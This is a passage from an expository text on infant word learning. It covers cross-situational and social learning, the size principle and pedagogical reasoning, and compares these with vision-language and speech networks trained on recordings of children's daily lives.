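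Other researchers have had less success. Colosimo, in *Visual Dynamics of Cross Situational Word Learning*, ran three near replications of the 2008 experiment and found no overall learning, although the infants could tell the new pictures apart. *No Evidence of Robust Noun-Referent Associations in German-Learning 6- to 14-Month-Olds* reports a similar failure with real words. The infants did not reliably look at the picture that a noun named, although English- and Norwegian-learning infants had done so in earlier work. However, Roembke, Simonetti and colleagues (2023), in *What have we learned from 15 years of research*, list many successful experiments with children and adults. They add that most of these used few words and tested people immediately afterwards, so it is unclear how much anyone retains. The ability appears to be real, but the evidence that infants depend on it at home is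 much weaker.

### One guess or a running tally

Smith and Yu pointed out that their 2008 result fits two different accounts of learning. In the associative account, the learner links each word to every object that has accompanied it, and the right link gradually becomes the strongest. In the other, often called propose-but-verify, the learner makes one guess about a word's meaning, keeps it while it fits, and makes a new guess when it fails.

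The order of the evidence helps to tell the two apart, because a simple tally would give the same final answer in any order. Medina and colleagues replaced the beeps in their videos with nonsense words, so that viewers could follow a word such as "vash" through five scenes. Some viewers saw one informative scene and four poor ones, in different orders. When the informative scene came first, 66% of guesses were right immediately after it, 41% after the fifth scene and 37% at the end of the experiment. When it came third or fifth, people did significantly worse at the end, although they had seen the same five scenes. With five poor scenes, accuracy did not improve. People who had guessed wrongly also did very badly on the next scene, as if they had kept no second candidate in mind.

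Later experiments with adults did find signs that people remember other candidate meanings. Roembke and colleagues describe one in which people relearned word–object pairs that they had apparently failed to learn. They did better on these than on new pairs, so they must have kept something from the first attempt. In another, people who clicked on the right object still glanced more at wrong objects that had often appeared with the word. Neither result would be possible if people stored only a single guess.

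Neither account, in its simplest form, explains why infants learned less well from the reordered slides. The tally was the same as before, so infants who only kept a tally should have learned just as well. The new order also let infants check each guess on the next slide, so those who only made guesses should have learned better. Attention to whatever had just changed seems to have interfered with learning, and neither simple account includes this. Roembke and colleagues favour a mixture in which associations build up gradually while explicit guesses and attention influence which ones form. The balance may change with age, since some evidence suggests that younger children keep only one guess per word.

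### Reading intentions or noticing what stands out

Researchers also disagree about what the child gets from other people. The psychologist Michael Tomasello holds that children learn words by working out what a speaker intends to draw their attention to, using gaze and pointing as evidence. Linda Smith and Chen Yu argue that much of the learning depends on an earlier, simpler process. Toddlers hold things close, and parents hold things out to them, so one object often fills most of the child's view when someone names it. The child can then associate the word with that object without considering anyone's intentions.

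*Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, an eye-tracking study of scenes recorded from infants' viewpoint, supports part of this. When infants heard a name, they tended to settle on one object, usually a large and central one. This works if that object is the one named, but otherwise produces a wrong link that later experience has to correct.

Discrepant labelling tests the two views directly, because the most prominent toy is the wrong one. The 18-month-olds' success rules out the idea that children of that age link a word only to what they themselves are looking at, but it does not prove that they were reading intentions. A child who has learned that adults usually look at interesting things could turn to the speaker's toy out of habit and associate the word with it. Baldwin's 1996 result is harder to explain this way, since the children could see the toy and still did not learn the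 word. To explain it by association, we would also have to assume that the speaker's gaze affects which pairings a child stores, or that an unexplained voice distracts the child from the toy.

The intention account explains word learning less well in younger children. Infants understand some words by 12 months, but there is little evidence that they use a speaker's intentions to learn words before about 18 months. Smith and Yu suggested that early associations may prepare children for the quicker, more deliberate learning they do when older. The results fit such a change with age better than they fit either account alone.

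Luchkina and Waxman (2021) propose a stronger test of whether a child understands that words refer to things. They think the best evidence comes from words for things that are out of sight, as in "Let's find your ball", because a child who understands these must connect the word to a mental representation of the ball. Smith and Yu doubt that reference and association can be separated so easily, since a word that is merely associated with an object can also make a child look for it.

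### What a live speaker adds

The best-known evidence that infants need a person in the room to learn concerns the sounds of speech, which children have to tell apart before they can tell words apart. Young infants can distinguish the sounds of all languages, but between 6 and 12 months they become much worse at distinguishing foreign ones. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tried to reverse this decline in American nine-month-olds from English-speaking homes.

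Over four weeks, each infant attended 12 sessions of 25 minutes. In the live sessions, a speaker of Mandarin or English read picture books and played with toys, made frequent eye contact and used the infant's name. Other infants watched recordings of the same Mandarin speakers using the same books and toys, or only heard them. Afterwards, the researchers played two Mandarin consonants that English lacks. They measured whether infants turned their heads when one changed to the other, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

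| Sessions | Infants who finished | Mandarin syllables heard, on average | Attention (1 to 5) | Result on the Mandarin sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live Mandarin | 10 of 16 | 33,120 | 3.53 | 65.7% |
| Live English | 11 of 16 | None | 3.59 | 56.7% |
| Mandarin video | 15 of 16 | 49,866 | 2.79 | No better than live English |
| Mandarin sound only | 13 of 16 | 49,866 | 1.48 | No better than live English |

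The infants who heard Mandarin from live speakers did as well on the test as infants in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives, even though 2 to 12 days had passed since their last session. The infants who were given recordings heard about 50% more Mandarin but showed no measurable learning.

The groups were small, and more than a third of the infants in the live Mandarin group did not finish. Infants also paid less attention to the recordings than to the live speakers, which could explain the difference without any special role for social contact. However, infants paid much more attention to the video than to the sound alone and learned no more from it. A live speaker also looks at the object they are talking about, and the infants followed that gaze, which may have helped them pick out individual words.

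Kuhl's *Is speech learning 'gated' by the social brain?* later extended the finding into a general hypothesis that social interaction determines whether an infant's statistical learning works on speech at all. Conboy (2015) adds some support. Infants' patterns of looking during sessions with live Spanish-speaking tutors predicted how strongly their brains later responded to a difference between Spanish sounds. This is a correlation, and infants who are more alert in general might do better on both measures. Infants have also learned speech sounds from a screen when they had a social partner, so the speaker may not need to be physically present.

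Some early learning does not require a live person. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites evidence that infants regained their sensitivity to faces of another race by watching daily videos, and that 12-month-olds regained their sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms by listening to a CD at home. If early learning does depend on a live person, this probably applies to speech more than to sights and sounds in general.

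### A framework that combines the cues

Explanations of word learning based on gaze, assumptions about words, statistics and live contact can be compatible. *Constructing language* (Rowland, Westermann and colleagues, 2026) combines such evidence in a constructivist framework, in which children build their language system from experience. In this account, children learn from several senses at once, and what they can learn changes as their bodies and social skills develop. A baby who starts to crawl can reach new toys, and one who starts to point can prompt an adult to name them. The framework therefore offers an explanation of why the same speech may be useless to a child at one age and informative a few months later.

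The framework is a proposal for building theories and does not test one. It does not establish how much each ingredient contributes, or whether a child deprived of one could make up for it with the others. It also does not explain how children adapt to the opportunities that different cultures and languages give them, which Rowland and colleagues list as a question for future work.

The accompanying comparison with AI is weaker. *Brains over Bots* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025) estimates that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years, and attributes children's advantage to how they learn. But ChatGPT's training text also covered law, chemistry and many languages, and the comparison does not separate the effect of social contact from that of touch, movement or inherited brain structure. Testing the explanation would require giving networks the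 same experience as a child and adding or removing one factor at a time.

### What a labelled photograph leaves out

The tapir network avoids much of the problem of reference because someone has already matched the word to the animal in each photograph, which a child cannot count on. Photographers also tend to make their subject large and central, much as toddlers do in their own view when they hold a toy. The output layer also contains a version of the one-name assumption. Its 100 probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of "tapir" must lower the combined probability of the other animals.

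When a neural network learns from a labelled photograph of a tapir, the label comes with no equivalent of the whole-object assumption, and nobody looks or points at the animal to single it out. No surrounding sentence, such as "Look at its funny nose", shows which part is being discussed. The photograph also leaves out the moments before and after the naming, when a parent may turn, reach or wait for the child to look. A parent who sees a child staring at the leaves can point again and say that the tapir is behind them, but the person who wrote the label can't notice what the network is relying on.

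## What networks learn from recordings of children's daily lives

A child and the tapir network receive different input and learn in different ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters more. Researchers have tried to separate the effects of these differences by training networks on recordings of what individual children saw and heard. If a network learns words from these recordings, everyday experience must contain enough information for a fairly simple learner to learn them. If it fails, the cause may be the network or something missing from the recordings.

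Most of these recordings are egocentric video, filmed from the child's viewpoint by a small camera on the child's head. Researchers transcribe the speech and pair each utterance with a still frame from the same moment. They do not label which words refer to which objects.

### Matching words to pictures

The networks trained on these pairs are vision-language models, which relate images and text. One part of each network turns a frame into a list of numbers, called a vector, and another part does the same for an utterance. The similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

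In contrastive learning, the training program takes a batch of pairs and adjusts the weights so that each utterance becomes more similar to its own frame than to the other frames. With N pairs in the batch, the loss for utterance i is

loss = −ln [ e^(k·s(i,i)) / (e^(k·s(i,1)) + e^(k·s(i,2)) + … + e^(k·s(i,N))) ],

where s(i,j) is the similarity between utterance i and frame j, and k is a positive number that magnifies differences in similarity. The program also calculates the loss in the other direction, from each frame to all the utterances, and averages the two.

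Suppose that a batch has three pairs and k is 10. The similarities might be as follows early in training:

| Utterance | Frame with ball | Frame with cup | Frame with cat | Probability of own frame | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Throw the ball" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| "Here's your cup" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 1.41 |
| "The cat's asleep" | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The average loss is 0.53 from utterances to frames and 0.38 from frames to utterances, or 0.45 overall. A network that gave every frame the same probability would have a loss of ln 3, or 1.10. The second utterance gets the largest correction, which moves it towards the cup and away from the ball.

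This is the same softmax and cross-entropy that the tapir network uses, but the correct answer is whichever frame accompanied the words. If a parent says "We'll see Grandma tomorrow" while the child is looking at a cup, the formula treats the sentence and the cup as a match. Such errors tend to cancel out over many utterances, because "tomorrow" accompanies all sorts of objects. Contrastive training is therefore a form of cross-situational learning on real images.

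### Sixty-one hours from one child

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues applied this method to 61 hours of recordings of one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. That is roughly 1% of the child's waking hours in that period, assuming about 4,000 a year. The network, which they call relatively generic, had no special mechanism for learning words.

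In the test, the network received a word and had to choose the matching picture from four. Science News' *How do babies learn words?* reports that it matched words such as "ball", "cat" and "car" to their images more often than not. It also had some success with photographs of objects from outside the recordings, which requires generalisation.

Scientific American presented the result as evidence that a learner can pick up word meanings quickly from little data without preprogrammed assumptions. This seems right for some names of objects. But the network's success without the whole-object assumption in one setting does not show that children learn without it, and choosing among four pictures is much easier than finding what a word refers to in a busy room. Contrastive training also built one useful assumption into the network's learning, that words and pictures from the same moment belong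 together.

Vong and Brenden Lake later repeated the experiment with recordings of two more children. According to Frank and colleagues, the networks again learned to match words with objects, but they did better with some children's recordings than with others.

### How rarely speech matches the view

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, measured how closely speech corresponds to pictures in a larger collection called BabyView, which then held 863 hours of video from children's head cameras. They used an existing vision-language model, trained on web images, to calculate the similarity between each utterance and its video frame. They then repeated the calculation with the utterances randomly shuffled. If people mostly talk about what is in view, the real pairs should score higher than the shuffled ones.

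If P is the distribution of similarities for the real pairs, Q the distribution for the shuffled pairs and M the average of the two, the alignment score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence

A = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution departs from another. The score is 0 if real pairs are indistinguishable from shuffled ones and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap at all.

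They then trained two kinds of network on each of four collections of roughly similar size. One kind was contrastive, and the other learned to write the text that accompanied an image. The test had about 3,700 questions on nouns, adjectives and grammar, and used words from each network's own training data. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Alignment score | Contrastive network | Text-writing network |
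|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' head cameras (BabyView) | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' wearable cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Pictures with curated captions | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

By this measure, the speech in the infants' recordings is barely more related to what is in view than random speech would be. A different measuring model also gave a much lower score for the infant video (0.059) than for the captions (0.969), although the exact scores depend on the model. The networks trained on infant video learned almost nothing that the test could detect.

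Lin and colleagues tested whether alignment was responsible by assigning increasing shares of the curated captions to the wrong pictures. The contrastive network scored 66.5% with no captions shuffled, 65.9% with a quarter shuffled, 64.6% with half, 61.2% with three quarters and 48.8% with all of them. The researchers conclude that alignment causes the difference between the collections.

Poor alignment is only one possible reason for the near-chance results. The network with three-quarters of its captions wrong still did better than those trained on instructional or infant video, so a network can learn a lot from a minority of good pairs. The curated captions also average ten words and describe the picture, while the utterances in the infant video average five. The pictures matter too, since vision networks trained on the infant video scored about 51 on a set of object-recognition tests,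 compared with about 66 for those trained on the curated pictures.

Training on images and text together also rarely improved the networks' vision or language, and often made them worse. Many researchers expect children to benefit from the combination, because hearing names might make it easier to see which objects belong together. Lin and colleagues have turned the problem into a public challenge, in which entrants may train only on the 863 hours of BabyView.

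### Better vision and the useful tenth

By October 2026, BabyView had grown enough for Frank and colleagues to use 2,441 hours of mostly English video from 48 children, which gave nearly 1.7 million pairs of a frame and an utterance. They wanted to separate learning to see from learning what words refer to, so they kept the weights of each network's vision encoder fixed. Contrastive training could then change only the word vectors and a layer connecting them to the images.

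They compared vision encoders trained on about 1.7 billion internet images with encoders trained on 9.7 million frames of the children's own video. Both groups used the same self-supervised method, DINOv3. In the main test, the network had to match a word for one of 60 common objects to one of four stock photographs.

The network with the best internet-trained vision encoder was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Networks with child-trained encoders clearly beat chance when they had plenty of data, but they scored much lower than those with internet-trained encoders at every size of training set. The stock photographs resemble internet images, which could have favoured the internet-trained encoders, so the researchers built a second test from frames of the children's videos that they had kept out of the word training. The internet-trained encoders also scored higher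 on that test.

All the encoders, including the child-trained ones, could group the stock photographs by category almost perfectly without any words. But these photographs show single objects on white backgrounds, while the word training used frames of cluttered homes. The child-trained encoders were much less useful for connecting a word with the right part of such a frame.

The researchers also measured referential alignment, or whether an utterance refers to something visible at that moment. A commercial vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged that 10% of the pairs were aligned. Two people checked 1,500 of the pairs, and their answers suggest that the real share is closer to the 16% mentioned earlier. In 7% of the pairs the speaker named the object, and most of the rest were remarks such as "look at that!"

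This tenth of the data was more useful than the whole. A network trained on it alone scored 88.8%, again with the best internet-trained vision. Removing these pairs from the full collection greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the same number of unaligned pairs, with similar nouns and sentence lengths, improved it slightly. Saying "ball" when no ball is in view therefore does not help this kind of network, although a child might learn something from it.

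Other changes mattered less. For the same amount of data, networks learned about as well from one or a few children as from many. Letting the network choose the best frame from the five seconds before or after an utterance produced some gains, mainly when its vision had been trained on internet data, but did not change the overall pattern. Parents sometimes name a thing just before or after it comes into view, but this mismatch in timing is evidently not the main obstacle to learning.

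At 4,000 waking hours a year, the whole collection amounts to about seven months of a child's experience. The networks began to match words with objects after a small part of it and then improved gradually. Children, by contrast, recognise few of the tested words at their first birthday, when they have had more experience than the networks, but their knowledge grows very fast in the second year. On a harder vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, the best network reached only 48%, and children's scores again rose more steeply.

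This comparison is rough because the network curves come from separate networks trained on different amounts of data, and each network went through its data up to 20 times in random order. The children's scores are also estimates from parents' reports, and babies may know some words before they can show it. Still, Frank and colleagues conclude that connecting words to images does not by itself produce the children's acceleration. They suggest that improvements in children's memory, attention, vision and social understanding may all contribute.

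### A thousand days of speech

A project at Princeton University recorded far more of each child's life. In *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project*, Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2026) describe placing cameras and microphones in the main rooms of 15 American homes with 17 infants. The equipment recorded for 12 to 14 hours a day over a median of 944 days. Families could ask the researchers to delete any recording, and the children can have theirs erased when they turn 18.

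In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) trained eight networks, each on the speech around a different one of these children. The networks received no images, so they could not learn what words refer to. They had to find speech sounds and words in a continuous stream of sound. Each network had an encoder, which learned to sort every 20 milliseconds of sound into one of 512 units, and a decoder, which learned to predict the next unit from the earlier ones.

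The network was trained on the child's days in order, and the daily amount of speech rose from two hours to eight by the age of 14 months. At the end of each day, the network was also trained again on speech from earlier days, most often recent ones. This replay imitates the way sleep is thought to strengthen memories. It was essential, because the network for a child with the pseudonym Coral learned few words from only one to five exposures to the material and needed about 25 to 30.

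The researchers counted a word as learned once the network confidently predicted its sequence of sounds at least 15 times. On average, the networks learned 37.5 of the 39 English speech sounds on the researchers' list, and those with enough data learned thousands of words. The amount of speech made a large difference. With 30% of Coral's daily speech, the network learned 80 of the 649 words on a standard checklist of early vocabulary by 24 months. With 70%, it learned about nine-tenths as many words as with all of the speech.

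Each network's progress closely matched that of its own child, whose parents reported each month which words on a checklist the child understood. The children understood half of the words at between 12 and 22 months of age. From 10% to 90% of the list, the networks' timing differed from the children's by an average of 22 days.

However, much of this match comes from fitting the networks to the children's data. The researchers used the age at which the child understood 50 words to set how often each network updated its weights, and the age at which the child knew half the list to time the decoder's learning. They also chose the amount of replay that gave the best fit. Reports of the children's comprehension ended at 16 months, so the researchers had to extrapolate beyond that age, and they also extrapolated part of the learning curve for three of the networks. They set the steepness of the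 curves less directly, and it matched only partially, since the networks tended to start later than the children and then learn faster.

A network can also predict the sounds of "cup" without connecting them to cups, whereas the parents were reporting what their children understood. The speech was cleaner than anything a child hears at home, because the researchers transcribed the recordings and had a speech synthesiser read them in a few clear female voices, which removed the noise and the original intonation. The experiment is good evidence that everyday talk is repetitive enough for a network to find words in it, given a great deal of repetition in training, but it is much weaker evidence about how children learn meanings.

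### Vision, social cues or action

The evidence for weak vision as the main obstacle is the most direct, because Frank and colleagues changed only the vision encoder. But the internet-trained encoders had learned from about 175 times as many images as the child-trained ones. Even the full set of children's video covers only about eight months of waking life, at one still picture per second, while a two-year-old has seen three times as much, in motion. The child-trained encoders may therefore have had too little material, or the wrong method for learning from it. The internet-trained encoders also benefit because photographers tend to make their subject large and central.

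Social cues could explain how children find the useful tenth of what they hear. The researchers found it with a commercial model that already knew the words, but a child who is just starting to learn words lacks that knowledge. The child could instead use the speaker's gaze or pointing. Toddlers who are more sensitive to such cues do tend to learn words faster, although this is only a correlation. For a network with internet-trained vision, selecting the aligned pairs raised accuracy by seven points. Gaze might help more, because it can indicate which object in the frame the speaker means, while the filter only selected utterances.

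None of the head-camera experiments described above gave the network gaze or pointing as a separate input. A parent's hand may appear in a frame, but nothing in the training singles it out, and a head camera does not record where the eyes are looking. Some older models did use social information. Chen Yu and Dana Ballard combined it with word statistics in 2007, and Frank, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled speakers' intentions in 2009. But models of that generation used simplified scenes, such as the words "look, a, ball" paired with a list of two objects, ball and shoe.

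The recordings used in *A computational model of early language acquisition from audiovisual experiences* (2019) come closer to what a proper test of whether gaze helps a network learn would need. They show 43 infants aged 6 and 7 months at home, and people marked by hand whether each named object was present and whether the infant was attending to it, but the data covered only 60 nouns. A larger test could train the same network, with the same vision encoder, on the same video with and without a record of gaze. Lin and colleagues list gaze, pointing and joint attention among the additions they think such networks need.

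They also list action. Vong noted that the network trained on one child's recordings struggled with "hand", a word infants usually learn early. Portside quotes his explanation that babies have a lot of experience with their own hands. Touch and movement might supply information that still pictures and transcripts lack.

Acting also changes what a child sees. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which toddlers and parents wore eye trackers while reading a picture book together. The children's pointing reduced uncertainty about what words meant more than the parents' did, and children learned words more efficiently when they took the lead. Children may point mainly at things that already interest them, which could account for some of the difference.

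Head-camera video preserves some results of a child's actions, such as the close views of toys that toddlers hold while a parent names them. But a network trained on the video is limited to the views that the child's movements produced. It cannot pick up a toy again or point at it to hear its name, and a larger collection of recordings would not change that. Raviv and colleagues propose developing a learner that has a body, acts in its environment and learns from the results.

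## Learning from the reason an example was given

Video from a child's head camera shows roughly what was in view when a parent spoke, but not why the parent chose to talk about a particular object. People treat such choices as evidence. Suppose a speaker of another language teaches someone the word "fep" by pointing out three Dalmatians. The learner will probably conclude that it means Dalmatians, because a speaker who meant dogs in general would probably have included another breed. The examples would support this conclusion much less if the three Dalmatians had just happened to walk past. Shafto, Goodman and Frank point out in *Learning from others* that the evidence people learn from in social settings results from other people's actions.

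### The size principle

A learner who only rules out meanings that don't fit would gain nothing from the second and third Dalmatian, since every Dalmatian is also a dog. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, instead compare how probable the examples would be under each meaning. If n examples come at random from the things a word names, then for a possible meaning h,

probability of the examples = (1 / size of h)ⁿ,

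where the size of h is the number of things it covers. They call this the size principle. It favours the smaller of two concepts that both fit, and more strongly with every example.

Suppose there are 100 dogs, 10 of them Dalmatians, and the learner starts out thinking that a word is five times as likely to mean "dogs" as "Dalmatians". The probability of seeing a particular Dalmatian is 1/10 if the word means Dalmatians and 1/100 if it means dogs. This ratio of 10 changes the odds on "Dalmatians" from 5 to 1 against to 2 to 1 in favour. After three Dalmatians, the ratio is 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, and the odds are 200 to 1 in favour.

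The calculation assumes that the examples are drawn only from feps. Suppose instead that somebody picks animals without regard to the word, and the speaker only says whether each one is a fep. The speaker would then say "yes" to a Dalmatian under either meaning, so the odds would not change.

| Dalmatians labelled "fep" | Odds if examples come from the concept | Odds if examples are picked regardless of it |
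|---|---|---|
| None | 5 to 1 for "dogs" | 5 to 1 for "dogs" |
| One | 2 to 1 for "Dalmatians" | 5 to 1 for "dogs" |
| Two | 20 to 1 for "Dalmatians" | 5 to 1 for "dogs" |
| Three | 200 to 1 for "Dalmatians" | 5 to 1 for "dogs" |

Psychologists call drawing examples from the concept strong sampling, and picking them independently of it weak sampling.

The size principle does not work without prior knowledge. The smallest concept that fits three Dalmatians is "these three animals", and a learner who considered every possible set of objects equally likely would always choose it and never generalise. Xu and Tenenbaum therefore limited their model to categories that people find natural, which they derived from people's ratings of how similar the objects were.

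### Three examples or one

To test the model, Xu and Tenenbaum asked 22 adults to help a puppet, Mr Frog, who spoke a different language. The adults saw photographs of one or three objects with a new name, then picked out the others with that name from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. In a later experiment, 36 children aged three and four saw real toys, with terriers in place of Dalmatians, and answered questions such as "Is this a fep?" The table uses dogs as its example, but the percentages are averages across animals, vegetables and vehicles.

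| Examples shown | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three breeds of dog | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three kinds of animal | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

Three examples of one breed made both groups much less willing to extend the word to other dogs. In the children's experiment, the adult named a single toy three times or each of three toys once, so the children heard the word equally often either way. The children evidently counted separate examples, because a learner that only counted how often the word accompanied certain features would have had nearly the same evidence in both cases.

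Spencer and colleagues (2011) questioned whether this narrowing comes from reasoning about how the examples were chosen. They argued that seeing three similar objects side by side makes their shared details easier to remember. When they showed the objects one at a time, the effect disappeared or reversed. To find out why, Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 online experiments with 50 participants each. They measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. It was large (1.10 to 1.43) whenever the trials with one example came first, even if the objects appeared one at a time. When the trials with three examples came first, it lay between 0.02 and −0.43, perhaps because people who had already seen three Dalmatians did not treat the next one as a lone example.

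*When More Evidence Makes Word Learning Less Suspicious* (2011) reports findings with children that are harder to reconcile with the model. Children who knew more about the categories narrowed their guesses less, and repeatedly emphasising the new words eliminated this narrowing. The size principle describes average behaviour well in some tasks, but it does not fully explain how children reach their answers.

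### The same examples from a different source

Xu and Tenenbaum ran a stronger test with new, computer-drawn objects, keeping the objects the same but changing who picked them. In one version, the experimenter pointed to three similar objects and named each one. In the other, the experimenter named one object, then offered a sticker to children who could find two more. The children usually picked objects very like the first, and the experimenter confirmed that they were right.

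Both groups ended up with three similar objects and the same word, but the children who had chosen two of the objects themselves did not know what the word meant when they chose, so their choices were not evidence that it had a narrow meaning. As the model predicts, these children applied the word to a wider range of objects than those who had learned from the experimenter's choices, and adults did the same.

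The original experiments tested only 14 adults and 24 children. Lewis and Frank repeated the adult experiment five times in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*. The first three attempts found no reliable difference, but the last two, which used objects more like the original ones, found one. The final experiment recruited 500 people and analysed data from 347. Together, the five repeats and the two original experiments show that people take account of who chose an example, but the estimated effect is 0.53, about a third of the 1.49 in the original adult experiment.

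### Teaching as inference

A helpful teacher does better than pick at random from the concept. Someone explaining what dogs are would avoid showing three Dalmatians, because a learner might draw the wrong conclusion. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two linked formulas. For a concept h and an example d,

chance that the teacher shows d ∝ (learner's belief in h after seeing d)^α

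learner's belief in h after seeing d ∝ (chance that the teacher shows d to teach h) × (prior belief in h).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and α measures how strictly the teacher prefers the most helpful examples. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1. Each formula depends on the other because the teacher and learner anticipate each other.

The Dalmatian example shows how this strengthens an inference. Under random choice from the concept, one Dalmatian left the learner with a belief of 1/3 in "dogs", while any other breed would have raised it to 1. A teacher who means "dogs" and follows the first formula therefore shows a Dalmatian with probability

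(10 × 1/3) / (10 × 1/3 + 90 × 1) = 0.036,

compared with 0.10 for a random choice. A learner who expects this will take a single Dalmatian as stronger evidence, and the odds for "Dalmatians" rise from 2 to 1 to 5.6 to 1. If the teacher now allows for this stronger inference, and the learner allows for that, the odds rise to about 12 to 1. Shafto and colleagues do not assume that people consciously go round this loop. The formulas describe where the reasoning ends up, and people may get there by a simpler route.

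They tested the model on 73 students, using a rectangle on a computer screen. Some students acted as teachers and marked points to help another person work out where the rectangle was. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points they placed inside the rectangle were in its corners and 97% of those outside were close to its edge, whereas random points would have been spread evenly. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside a rectangle drew one with the points near its corners, but students who had picked the two points themselves did not.

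The fit was worse when learners saw one point inside and one outside. In this case, only students who had first acted as teachers treated the inside point as a likely corner, so people may not always work out a teacher's strategy unless they have tried teaching.

In another experiment, 84 people saw three lines as examples of a category and judged which other lines belonged to it. Some were told that a teacher had selected the lines and others that the lines were a random sample, regardless of how the lines had actually been chosen. People who believed a teacher had selected them accepted a narrower range of lengths. They would expect a teacher to show the extremes, whereas a random sample could easily miss them.

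### What a demonstration leaves out

If a teacher knows everything relevant and wants to help, a learner can also draw conclusions from what the teacher does not show. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, tested whether this makes children explore less. Their toy, built from coloured pipes, had four hidden functions. One tube squeaked when pulled, another lit up, a pad played notes and a third tube contained a mirror that showed the child's face reversed.

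The researchers gave the toy to 85 children aged four and five at a science museum. For one group, the experimenter said "I'm going to show you how my toy works" and made the tube squeak. For a second, she gave the same demonstration, then said she had to stop and attend to something else. A third group saw her appear to discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth saw none of the toy's functions. She then encouraged every child to play and work out how the toy worked.

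| What the children saw | Average play time | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson on the squeak | 119 seconds | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 180 seconds | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| Accidental discovery | 133 seconds | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No function shown | 206 seconds | 6.15 | 1.15 |

The children who received the complete lesson tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. Playing time doesn't fully explain the difference, because the accidental group played only slightly longer and the difference also appeared in the number of actions in the first minute. The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison, because these children saw the same friendly demonstration but had a reason to think it was incomplete.

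In a second experiment with 64 children, some watched the experimenter teach another child or their own parent. Children who overheard a lesson for another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.50 found by children taught directly, while those who overheard a lesson for their parent found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues explain that a lesson meant for another child also suits a listener who knows about as much as that child, while an adult might need to be shown something different. They could not rule out that children paid more attention to the other child than to the parent, but both groups learned the squeak equally well.

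The children reasonably inferred that the toy had no other functions, and they were wrong only because the experimenter had deliberately held back three. A good teacher can save a child a lot of trial and error, but an ignorant or hurried one may discourage the child from finding out more.

### Natural pedagogy and its critics

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely argue that children are prepared from infancy to be taught. According to their theory of natural pedagogy, infants respond to ostensive cues, which are signals such as eye contact or hearing their name. An infant who notices these cues expects to be taught something that applies beyond the present situation.

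József Topál and colleagues tested this in 2008 using a well-known mistake that infants make. An adult repeatedly hides a toy under container A, then hides it under container B in full view. Ten-month-olds often keep searching under A. They made this mistake much less often when the adult hid the toy without looking at them or calling their names. According to the pedagogical account, infants who were looked at and called by name had taken the earlier trials as a lesson that the toy belongs under A.

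Some critics think that ostensive cues work mainly by catching an infant's attention. In *Is ostension any more than attention?* (2014), Szufnarowska and colleagues found that six-month-olds also followed an adult's gaze after she caught their attention by shivering, without addressing them. If a meaningless movement can have the same effect, gaze following after eye contact is weak evidence that infants recognise teaching.

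In the toy experiments, children explored widely after an interrupted lesson even though the adult had addressed them directly, and narrowly after a lesson for another child. Direct cues were therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the children to treat a demonstration as teaching. But the children were four or five years old, and Bonawitz and colleagues point out that children that age could have learned other ways to recognise teaching. The results limit what ostensive cues can explain in older children, but they do not refute a claim about infants.

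### Why a classifier does not ask who chose the photograph

The size principle depends on the probability of the examples given the concept. A network trained to classify photographs instead learns the probability of the label given the photograph. Its loss does not account for how likely anyone was to choose that photograph.

Suppose engineers train a network on photographs of Dalmatians labelled "fep", together with cats and lorries that have other labels. The loss on these photographs can be equally low whether or not the network would call a poodle a fep. Adding more Dalmatians would not change this, because the loss contains no penalty for a concept that is too broad. The network's response to a poodle depends on its inductive bias, so engineers who care how it labels poodles have to add labelled poodles. Shafto and colleagues make a similar criticism of neural-network models in psychology,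 which usually specify how the weights change but not where the data came from.

Engineers can build such assumptions into a learning program. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) examines how people teach regular expressions, the patterns computers use to search text, by giving strings that match and strings that do not. The helpful examples tended to come in clusters. As a proof of concept, the researchers added reasoning about teaching to an existing learning algorithm.

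Language models, by contrast, are pretrained to predict the examples as well as the labels. A model that predicts a whole page has to predict which dogs the writer mentions, and that choice may depend on what the writer is trying to explain. In supervised fine-tuning, a reason stated in the request can also change how probable the response is.

### Insecure code, with and without a reason

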